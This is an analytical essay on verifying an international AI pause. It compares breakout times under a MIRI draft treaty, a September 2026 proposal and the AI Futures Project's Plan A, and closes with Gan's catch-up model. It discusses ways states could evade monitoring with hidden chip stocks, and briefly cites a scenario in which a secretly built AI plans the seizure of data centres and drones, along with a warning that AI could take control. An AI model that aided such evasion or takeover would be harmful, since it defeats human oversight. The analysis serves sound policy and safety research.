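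Verification technology was still immature in August 2026. The Institute for Progress reviewed data-centre metering, verification features on chips, and spot checks that repeat part of a computation. It also reviewed AI inspectors, which would read the owner's records, report only whether the owner had kept the agreement, and then have their memory wiped. It found none of these ready to use, and most promising methods had not reached a working prototype. It estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working in the field. An agreement signed today would have to rely on satellites, customs records, visits, interviews and spies.

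### How soon each method would reveal a new run

No inspectorate exists for AI chips, so there is no record of how long detection takes. The table gives rough estimates for a large run that the owner tries to hide.

| Method | Ready in 2026? | At a declared site | At a secret site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept by chips | No | Hours to days | Not at all, unless chips need a licence |
| Network taps or sensors | No | Days to two weeks | Not at all |
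| Monthly visits and interviews | Yes, with the owner's consent | Two to six weeks | Not at all |
| Location checks | Not yet required | Not at all | Days after chips disappear, possibly before training |
| Satellite images | Yes | Usually not at all | Months before training if construction is visible, otherwise one to three months after the site starts up |
| Informants and intelligence | Yes | Weeks to months, or never | Weeks to months, or never |

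The estimate for monthly visits allows up to a month until the next visit and up to two weeks to analyse the findings. It assumes that inspectors can see enough records to recognise the run, but owners might withhold those records to protect commercial secrets.

How soon satellite images reveal new capacity depends partly on how often someone checks. Epoch AI's timeline for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has no observations between 7 June and 18 August 2026. Over that interval, the estimated capacity roughly doubled, from 41,000 to 81,000 H100e. A cluster of 81,000 H100e could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about half that time. A government could buy images every week, weather permitting, but they would show only that the site was operating. The signs of operation at Huawei's buildings were blurred fan blades, water vapour and parked cars, which would look the same whether the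 chips were being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

Thermal images could help outsiders a little. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using satellites such as HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, which can distinguish details about 3.5 metres across. These satellites might show when a data hall begins to heat up, but a cluster that switched from commercial work to a forbidden run might give off about as much heat as before.

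Leaks can take months. The Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025, and the press reported it in June. Governments may learn sooner. Epoch AI notes that US officials had stopped shipments to Supermicro's alleged front company long before prosecutors published their case.

These delays are long compared with the breakout times estimated earlier. An experienced developer could use Colossus 2 to produce a model with a main training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 42 days, or 21 if it had finished its trial runs beforehand. Monthly visits might find the shorter project only after it had ended. Chip records and sensors would be fast enough to detect either project while it was under way, but these tools are not ready.

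A secret site is probably easiest to detect before training starts. The Federation of American Scientists says a data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months to complete, long enough for even occasional satellite images to show the work. Missing chips and new power connections could also provide early warning. But xAI had Colossus running in 122 days by using an existing factory, and satellite images might show very little of a project that did the same with less than 100 megawatts.

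## Two proposals that set AI limits by time

If inspectors are slow to notice a forbidden training run, negotiators can try to make the run take longer. A draft treaty from November 2025 does this by limiting chips and FLOP, and anyone can calculate the breakout times from those limits. A proposal from September 2026 instead starts with a breakout time and derives the limits from it, as negotiators did for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

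### Three FLOP lines and a sixteen-chip limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the full text of the draft treaty. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task), for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead the agreement through a council in which each has a veto.

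The draft sets three limits on training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may give a model that predates the agreement more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.
- Any run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

The upper limit on training compute is low. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that amount, and training Grok 4 probably took about 500 times that amount. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, and use FLOP only as a proxy for it.

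Any cluster of more than 16 H100e would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. In a talk three months earlier, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) had put the limit at eight.

The table shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster would need to reach each threshold. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation. The last column uses the 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation from the earlier examples.

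| Line | 16 H100e, 8-bit at 50% | 16 H100e, 16-bit at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, approval needed | 7 days | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP, ban on further training | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, ban on new models | 2 years | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues conclude that someone with undeclared chips could reach the lowest line but would take impractically long to reach the ban on new models. They don't discuss the middle line, which is only 73 days away. That line is also close to the amount of training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1. This training took 147,000 chip-hours, or about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP if DeepSeek's chips worked as fast on R1 as they had on V3. Limited memory offers some protection, because 16 H100s could not hold a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they could hold many smaller open-weight models.

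The draft's timetable for finding existing chips follows a similar logic:

| Cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 H100e | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100e | 2 years | Year 2 |

Authorities would register clusters of each size by about the time a cluster of that size could finish a banned run, except for the very largest, which are hard to hide anyway. The treaty text is stricter than this timetable, giving countries 120 days to consolidate every cluster above the limit.

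Finding the smaller clusters is the difficult part. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposed agreements and concluded that the search for hidden chips would be the first measure to fail as a dangerous run needed fewer chips. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones. In their summary, *Is a pause enforceable?*, they suggest that a pause is enforceable only while a violation needs more than about 10,000 H100e, and active concealment could raise that threshold.

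The draft's FLOP thresholds are far below this level. A cluster slightly too small for satellites to find could cross the 10²⁴ threshold in little more than a day. For clusters of between 16 and 10,000 H100e, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, interviews and informants. Scher and colleagues say they do not know how hard it would be to find a cluster of 1,000 chips, and they expect real difficulty below 100.

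### What a country could do with its consolidated chips

The two-year figure applies only to someone who hides a small cluster. The draft lets countries keep their large clusters in monitored sites so that people can go on using existing models. A government that expelled the inspectors would have all the chips in its monitored sites. By the formula, Colossus 2 could do 10²⁴ FLOP in half an hour, but in practice preparation would take most of the time. The earlier estimate of 21 to 42 days was for an experienced developer and assumed a much larger main run. Researchers who had not trained a large model for years would presumably be slower.

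A country that wants to leave the agreement must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A country that followed these rules would leave with almost nothing, but a government in a hurry to build superintelligence would have no reason to follow them.

In discussing this objection, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They decided against scrapping them because existing models are useful and because they think tracking and enforcement can work. Consolidating chips in a few known places also makes them easier to watch and, as a last resort, to destroy. The council could also cap chip production to stop countries from building up a surplus.

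They mention stronger measures without adopting them. Each side could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, or chips could require regular licences from several governments. Countries could also keep their chips in a third country. Any of these measures, if it worked, could considerably increase the time an open breakout takes. Koopmanschap and Barten count on cutting the power to a whole site if other controls fail. But they consider only technical feasibility, and a government that has expelled the inspectors also controls the power supply.

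### Why the draft restricts research

Even the two-year breakout time would shrink as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues assume that the FLOP needed for a given ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, 16 H100e could match today's two-year training run in eight months after one year, and in under three months after two. To keep the breakout time at two years, the agreement would have to lower the chip limit to about five H100e after one year and fewer than two after two years.

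The draft would therefore ban research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. The agreement's technical staff could test the resulting models to see whether developers were getting more capable models from the same amount of computation.

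If they were, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the FLOP lines or the chip limit, or widen the research ban. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either the United States or China could therefore block a lasting change, even if its own researchers had made the change necessary.

### Choosing the breakout time first

The September 2026 proposal would cap models at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach the danger line. That line is AI that can improve itself without human help or can help someone carry out a biological attack. The target is deliberately longer than the year that governments are assumed to need. If a three-year estimate is three times too long, governments still have a year, whereas the same error in a one-year estimate would leave them four months.

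The permitted level and the chip limit can be traded against each other. A rough version of the relationship is

**breakout time = work remaining ÷ (chips × efficiency of methods)**

In the author's example, a pause that allowed models as strong as GPT-6 might have the same breakout time as one that limited models to the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 but allowed twice as many chips. If someone leaked a method that made training 20 per cent more efficient, the authority in charge could reduce the chip limit by a sixth. It could also order developers to destroy the strongest permitted model and return to its predecessor. If someone published the weights of a model above the permitted level, everyone's chip limit would fall.

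The formula overestimates how much time chip limits add when stocks are very large, because more chips then speed up only part of the work. For example, halving the stock at Colossus 2 would add much less time than the formula predicts.

The author also wants developers to destroy some existing weights, at least those of GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The author thinks AI is only one to two years from fully improving itself, so pausing at the current frontier would not achieve the target breakout time of two to three years.

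### Progress that speeds itself up

The proposal's central argument is that better AI helps people build the next AI. A model 80 per cent of the way to the danger threshold might be harmless in itself, but a rogue developer could use it to cover the remaining 20 per cent quickly.

A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the whole distance takes five years, and the speed of progress grows fourfold along the way, by the same percentage for each equal step. The share of the total time left after covering a fraction p of the distance is then

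**(4⁻ᵖ − ¼) ÷ ¾**

The table compares this with the estimate someone would get by assuming that progress continues at its average speed so far.

| Permitted level | Estimate from past speed | Actual time left |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the way | 51 months | 26 months |
| 60% | 30 months | 15 months |
| 80% | 13 months | 6 months |

Raising the permitted level from 60 to 80 per cent covers half the remaining distance but uses up 57 per cent of the remaining time. The larger problem is that the estimate is about twice the true figure in every row. The proposal's margin for error would cover this overestimate, but not a much steeper acceleration.

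The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's summary of the assessment in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

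METR uses the period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, and would not be surprised if the true speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the speed in that period. If negotiators had estimated a breakout time of two to three years from the old pace, a team working twice as fast would need 12 to 18 months. Across METR's whole range, the team would need between 8 and 28 months. At three times the old pace, a two-year target would leave governments eight months instead of the year it was meant to guarantee.

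The finding has several weaknesses. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusion.

AI's gains are also uneven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's own tests, which show rapid improvement on the kinds of task that matter for AI research. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that a large increase in the amount of code a company writes does not necessarily speed up its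 research by the same amount. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI cannot help with the other half, even instant coding would only double the researcher's output.

A single doubling also doesn't show that the acceleration will keep compounding. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has changed its forecasts because of METR's report. All its forecasters now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In August, the member with the shortest timeline gave only a 50 per cent chance of this before 2029.

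The evidence supports the direction of the argument more strongly than it supports any particular rate, and it comes from a company that had over a million H100e at the end of 2025. AI agents need chips to run on, so a covert team with a few thousand chips would probably gain less from using agents. An open breakout with a country's whole stock would gain much more, and it already had the shorter breakout time.

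### Nobody can measure the distance

An analyst can calculate how much more enrichment a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much more work separates current models from the danger line. Even the present speed of progress is in dispute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

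Developers do not have a precise answer either. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A country that wanted to keep its strongest models could easily choose the more reassuring number.

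The September proposal sensibly leaves a margin for this, but a margin of three covers only errors up to that factor, and the distance could be more uncertain than that. Scher's answer is to stop early. He compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is.

Whoever sets a FLOP limit still has to guess how much training is dangerous, but inspectors can at least check compliance with it. Like the Iran deal, an AI agreement would probably need both a target time and limits that inspectors can check. The draft treaty sets such limits but doesn't state a target time, while the September proposal states one but gives no figures for chips or FLOP.

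### Research is hard to police

Both proposals depend on a research ban, and Scher calls verifying it one of the plan's weak points. A few researchers could develop a better training method without a large cluster, and the result might fit in a short document. The draft treaty would have inspectors interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A method developed in secret would also be hard to use in an approved run, since inspectors would check the code against the list of permitted methods.

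This reply is weaker if AI does much of the research. Inspectors would then have to find out what existing models were working on, as well as what people were doing. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not clearly able to do much to advance AI research, so it was reasonably safe to let people keep running them. METR's findings suggest this is no longer true. One data centre could use a model to answer customers' programming questions while another used the same model, on the same kind of chips, to improve a training method.

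The draft treaty lets inspectors order chips to be switched off when they cannot verify how the chips are being used. That might work, but if inspectors had to do it often, countries would lose the services that the treaty was meant to preserve.

### Models that already exist

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano goes further and warns that AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026). If he is right, a pause at the current frontier would start with a breakout time of a year at most.

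Destroying the strongest weights would add only the time a developer needs to catch up from the best published model. The September author puts open-weight models six to eight months behind the frontier. Adding this to the author's one to two years gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months, so destroying every unpublished frontier model might still leave breakout time below the two-year minimum. The November forecasts suggest that even this range is too long. The developers would also still have staff who remembered how they trained the destroyed models.

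Inspectors also could not be sure that the weights were gone, because they can watch a company delete a model but cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere. Chips are easier to count, and inspectors can watch someone destroy them. A deeper cut in chips would gain time more dependably, but it would also take away computing that people use for permitted services.

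## Plan A: a covert project or an open collapse of the deal

The draft treaty and the September proposal both gain time by limiting chips. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) would instead let the world's stock of AI chips keep growing under joint supervision, and have each side prepare to destroy most of its share if the agreement fails.

*AI 2040* is a fictional scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues about a US-Chinese deal they call Plan A. They recommend the deal but do not predict it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo for *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, report that he and his colleagues give something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance. In the scenario, the two governments reach agreement in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen says the aim is to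 spread the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises how the plan works. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. They then raise the permitted level of AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they pause at models about as good as the best human experts, and use those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe. AI companies have to publish their research, so each government can see what the other's companies are doing.

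The deal could fail in two ways. One side could secretly keep some chips and carry on, or the deal could collapse and both sides could openly start racing again.

### How much computing a cheat could hide

The scenario's supporting analysis gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese effort could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's AI computing, with an 80 per cent range of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent. The estimate assumes that China starts hiding chips a year before the deal, and that the United States enforces the deal well but never gets unambiguous evidence of a violation. The authors think an American project could probably hide a similar share, though they have studied that case less closely. Astral Codex Ten uses 1.5 per cent, slightly above the top of the range.

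In the scenario, the covert project has roughly 500,000 H100e, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. The project's share is 0.25 per cent, half the median estimate. Both stock figures look plausible. The world's stock would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year from the end of 2025 to reach 200 million, which is slower than in 2025, when it tripled. The hidden stock is smaller than Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, although those chips were scattered among many owners and some will have worn out by 2029.

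Plan A lets the declared stock grow, which makes the inspectors' job harder. To rule out 500,000 hidden H100e in a world with 200 million, they have to account for all but 0.25 per cent of the total. With two billion, they would have to account for all but 0.025 per cent.

### Why the authors expect a covert project to be slow

By the earlier arithmetic, an experienced team with 500,000 H100e could produce a model with a main run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven months. But according to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach a much more distant danger line, an AI that can set off rapid self-improvement and give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Improving the models of 2029 to that level would take many experiments and training runs, and the AI Futures Project considers computing a key driver of that progress.

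About half of the scenario's 200 million H100e goes to AI research, 200 times as much compute as the covert project has. The covert project would need almost seven months to do what the declared research chips do in a day. This ratio overstates the covert project's disadvantage, because the declared chips belong to many companies that repeat some of each other's work. A company with a tenth of the declared research chips would have only 20 times as many as the covert project.

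The covert team can also use whatever leaks from the declared developers. One of the scenario's authors estimated how much would leak under three sets of rules. The estimate assumes that half of all progress comes from better methods and data and half from more training computing. Stolen weights count as leaked computing, because the thief gets the benefit of the training without having to pay for it. So

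**total leak = ½ × share of methods and data that leaks + ½ × share of weights that leaks**

| Rules | Methods and data that leak | Weights that leak | Total leak | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency: outsiders can read almost all training code | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency: isolated auditors send out agreed information | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
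| Algorithmic security: isolated auditors send out only an occasional yes or no | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The published table labels the methods column as the share defended, but the totals add up only if the column shows the share that leaks. All these percentages are one author's guesses.

Even when companies publish everything, the author expects a third of the progress in methods and data to stay out of a covert project's reach. Some of that progress is in huge collections of training tasks or software designed around particular chips. Other methods help only at a scale the covert project cannot match. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, which gives this last point some support.

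Plan A uses total research transparency, although this option leaks the most. The authors think regulators cannot write good safety rules unless many independent experts can look at the research. They also want companies in many countries to catch up with the leaders, so that no small group controls the only advanced AI. To limit the damage from leaks, the plan slows the search for better methods and gets more of its progress from additional chips, which guards can protect. If four-fifths of progress came from computing, the total leak under full transparency would fall from 38 to 21 per cent. If only one-fifth came from computing, the leak would rise to 56 per cent.

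### When the declared developers pause

A covert project that gets 38 per cent of everyone else's progress without doing the work itself still falls further behind each year, as long as the others keep advancing. It can start to catch up when they stop, which in Plan A happens in the mid-2030s.

As a rough illustration, suppose both sides start from the same models, the declared developers advance for five years and then pause, and nothing useful leaks during the pause. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, a covert team with one two-hundredth of the chips progresses at about 7 per cent of the declared developers' pace. The second row of the table assumes 25 per cent, because safety rules would slow the declared developers and the covert team would ignore them.

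| Covert team's own pace | Total research transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% of the declared pace | 39 years | 49 years | 61 years |
| 25% of the declared pace | 7 years | 10 years | 14 years |

The table shows how long the covert team needs to catch up after the pause begins. It would then have to go further to reach superintelligence. Most of the results fit the claim of more than a decade, but they depend heavily on how much research a small stock of chips can support, which nobody has measured. At the faster pace, the strictest secrecy rules add about six years to the catch-up time, but they also deprive the public of all the safety-relevant information.

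Plan A's second reason for confidence is that, by 2040, lie detectors and AI auditors that protect commercial secrets would show whether anyone was running a covert project. This may be right, but the technology would have to work, and governments would have to let rivals question their officials using lie detectors.

Larsen says covert projects are much more worrying if the deal starts after AI research has largely been automated, because the cheater would bring more capable models into its covert project. In the scenario, the deal starts about a year before that point. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and Lifland and colleagues have since published forecasts with even earlier dates. A real agreement in 2029 might therefore come too late for this part of the argument to apply.

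Critics also doubt that regulators could slow research as much as the plan needs. One reader, replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement, imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics notice that the company's model seems slightly smarter, but by the time American officials have raised the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the technique. The reader doubts that this kind of regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two. According to another comment there, co-author Romeo Dean partly agreed on a podcast, conceding that slowing research would depend mostly on regulation, since publishing research can also motivate the people who do it.

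Another reader worries that someone might publish a method so efficient that a dangerous model could run on modest hardware. Plan A would have little protection against this. Anyone, including a covert team, could use the method, and every estimate based on counting chips would be wrong. Plan A favors getting progress from chips partly because nobody can take back a published idea.

### Why a collapse would start a faster race

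In an open collapse, both governments drop the rules and use all the computing power they have. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the governments might then have ten or even a hundred times as much as when they signed the deal. If the stock doubled every year, it would reach ten times its original size after 3.3 years and a hundred times after 6.6.

The table shows how this could affect a race to superintelligence that would have taken two years with the original stock. Research speed is assumed to rise in proportion to computing power in one column, and only with its square root in the other.

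| Growth in computing during the deal | Speed proportional to computing | Speed rises with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 24 months |
| 10-fold | 2.4 months | 7.6 months |
| 100-fold | 1 week | 2.4 months |

The one-week figure is unrealistic, because experiments and training runs take a minimum time however many chips they use. But the table doesn't account for the permitted models being as good as the best human experts by the mid-2030s. This would shorten the race, because the racers would have less progress left to make and more capable AI to help them make it. If other states needed four months to respond, a race of 2.4 months would end before they could act.

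Plan A therefore increases both countries' latency every year it lasts. The 2015 Iran deal instead reduced Iran's latency by cutting its stock of enriched uranium. In *Plan A*, a list of questions for further research, Larsen (2026) credits the main criticism to Tom Davidson, who calls the extra chips "dry tinder". One of Larsen's co-authors accepts that the extra chips could make a collapse more dangerous than never having slowed down.

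### Data centres in Mongolia and Canada

The proposed remedy is to make the growth in computing reversible. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its new ones in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend its data centres there against the other. If the deal broke down, each would destroy its own chips as it left so that the other could not seize them. The proposed name for this arrangement is mutually assured compute destruction.

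They chose these places because each rival could credibly threaten to move in. If the data centres were much further from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, or one might capture and hold them. Both might also decide that destroying the chips was too much trouble, which would leave all the computing power available for the race. It seems much better for owners to wreck their own machines than for rivals to aim missiles at data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. The interview's summary also mentions an alternative, a kill switch that lets each side remotely disable the other's new chips.

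Both countries would keep an agreed reserve of chips at home, roughly in proportion to what each had before the deal. If the deal collapsed, each would start using its reserve, and neither would have gained on the other. The reserves could also include things that would make a later race safer, such as chips with one model's weights built into the hardware, which can run only that model, or models trained with safer but less efficient methods.

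This could greatly shorten the response time. If a neighbour or a kill switch can force the destruction of the chips within days, detection can take up nearly all of a 2.4-month race. The remedy would work best against a government that openly expelled the inspectors, but it would do nothing about chips that a covert project had already hidden.

It also has several weaknesses, the most obvious being chip factories. If the stock had doubled every year until it reached two billion H100e, factories would have made a billion in the last year. At that rate they could replace a reserve of 200 million in under three months, so the countries would have to disable the factories as well.

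Knowledge would also survive, and after ten years of published research, many more companies would know how to build advanced AI. One reader pointed out that a collapse could turn a race between a few American companies into a race between dozens of companies around the world. Plan A favors spreading knowledge for other reasons, so this is a drawback of the plan that destroying chips cannot remove.

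The threat to destroy the chips might also lose credibility as economies came to depend on them. In the scenario only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by the mid-2030s, and everyone else lives on a dividend that the government ties to computing. A president who ordered the destruction of most American computing would be cutting off most of the population's income. That is a strong reason to stay in the deal, but also a reason to hesitate if the other side breaks it in a small way. China could test that hesitation with a series of minor violations, none serious enough to justify the loss.

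Investors may object before any of this happens. A critic in the same discussion expected them to dislike putting data centres in Mongolia under threat of Chinese bombing, and guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a market crash 30 to 50 per cent as large as the one from announcing the destruction of the whole chip industry.

### Which failure is more likely

One author uses a colleague's estimate that a slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously declining within ten years. The author puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the others to abandon it, at 20 per cent. The author thinks a successful covert project would turn out slightly worse than a collapse, but not by enough to outweigh the difference in probability, and so considers collapse the bigger and more neglected danger.

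These numbers are judgments, and there is no record of AI agreements to check them against. If the risk is constant, a 50 per cent chance of failure over ten years works out to about 7 per cent a year, or 29 per cent over a five-year deal. Astral Codex Ten points to nuclear agreements as precedents. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023, while the United States left the Iran deal after about two years. Because these examples differ so much, any estimate from 20 to 80 per cent would be defensible.

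The 20 per cent figure looks high for a project that has half a per cent of the world's computing and needs more than a decade, especially as the author thinks that perhaps neither government will try. It presumably includes the chance that the calculations are wrong. The catch-up times above suggest that an error of a few years in the estimate of how long a small team needs would be enough.

The two risks are also connected. A government that suspected a covert project might leave the deal even if none existed, and a government that expected the deal to collapse would have more reason to start one. Lengthening the deal increases both risks, so Plan A proposes using the time to do safety research with increasingly capable models and then finishing, rather than pausing for fifty years.

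The loudest objection to Plan A, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a round-up of responses by Zvi Mowshowitz, is that superintelligence is not coming any time soon. If that is right, a covert project would need far longer than a decade, and the deal would impose large burdens for little benefit. The pace of AI progress in 2026 makes this objection harder to believe than it was a few years ago, but it is still unclear how much power a superintelligent system would give its owner.

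### Dismantling the chips instead

Other critics accept the danger and want to remove the computing power altogether. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one proposed destroying a large share of existing chips, the factories that make them, and the machines that equip those factories. The critic thought that if the pause then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced models again. Scher and colleagues had similarly estimated a decade or more. Governments could use that time to revive the agreement, and they would not need data centres in Mongolia.

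Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but it would make a covert project more dangerous. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips give their owner little advantage, because everyone else has vastly more. If the rest of the world has none, the same chips could put their owner ahead of everyone. Kokotajlo imagines a covert team in 2040 that has made its methods 10 to 100 times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research, while the other governments are still negotiating how to restart.

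The critic answered that a covert project would have much less to exploit in a world without chips. Under Plan A, a team that secretly built a smarter AI could use it to plan how to seize a few per cent of the declared data centres, along with the robots and drones that a decade of rapid growth had produced. In a world that had dismantled its chips, the team would first have to build factories and robots, and other countries would probably notice and bomb them. The critic also thought that spies would have an over 70 per cent chance of uncovering the project, and that most hidden chips would fail after about five years and could not be replaced.

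The point about seizure is a good one, because it means the size of the hidden stock is not all that matters. A covert team with 500,000 H100e only needs to become capable enough to take over some of the other 200 million. The critic's claim that neither government would try is weaker. Another participant replied that, however low the limit, each country could always gain power by building AI slightly stronger than it allowed. Fear of AI would lead governments to choose a stricter limit, but it would not remove the temptation to exceed it.

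Larsen suggests a middle course, in which governments limit AI mainly by restricting chips and let research on methods continue. This would leave less computing power for a race if the deal collapsed, and Larsen thinks it would be easier to enforce. One participant who had worked on the scenario thought it could gain 15 to 30 years on its own. But better methods would account for more of the progress, and a covert team could use them on its hidden chips. A deal that relies less on growing the declared stock has to rely more on finding every hidden chip.

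## Gan's model: why the time to respond shrinks during a pause

Plan A would let the world's stock of AI chips keep growing while governments held back the models. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculated how that growth would affect a country's time to respond if the other side cheated. In Gan's main example, the country with the better models starts a joint pause with 12 months to respond to a breakout. Two years later it has less than six months, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed. Gan also calculated how long both countries would consider the necessary monitoring worthwhile. Gan (2026) used the same equations for AI progress in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* to study a monthly cap on the risk of catastrophe.

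### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

Gan calls the two countries the leader and the follower. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. The rest of its progress is diffusion, which reaches it through channels like those that helped DeepSeek. Diffusion closes a fixed share, d, of the remaining gap each month, because a follower that is far behind has more to copy. When the gap is G, the follower's monthly progress is

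**a + d × G**

If the leader halts, the follower gains on it quickly at first and then more slowly as there is less left to copy. Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is

**G(t) = (G₀ + a ÷ d) × e^(−dt) − a ÷ d**

Setting this to zero gives the time the follower needs to catch up:

**catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ d, where u = d × G₀ ÷ a**

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader halts. Nobody can observe it directly, so Gan infers it from two estimates in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. These are that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, the lead in months is G₀ ÷ (a + d × G₀), and so

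**catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u**

With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, the ratio is 2, u is about 3.9 and d is about 13 per cent a month. When the leader halts, diffusion supplies u ÷ (1 + u), or about 80 per cent, of the follower's progress. The table shows how a gap of 100 points changes with these values.

| Months after the leader halts | Gap left | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
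|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower covers more than two-thirds of the distance in the first six months and needs another six for the rest. A six-month lead therefore gives the leader a year before the follower catches up.

The 80 per cent figure depends heavily on the length of the lead. With the same 12-month catch-up time, diffusion would supply 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the lead were four months, and 58 per cent if it were eight. The estimate of the lead fits published measurements of Chinese models, which suggested a lead of three to eight months. The one-year catch-up time is much harder to check, because no leading country has ever paused.

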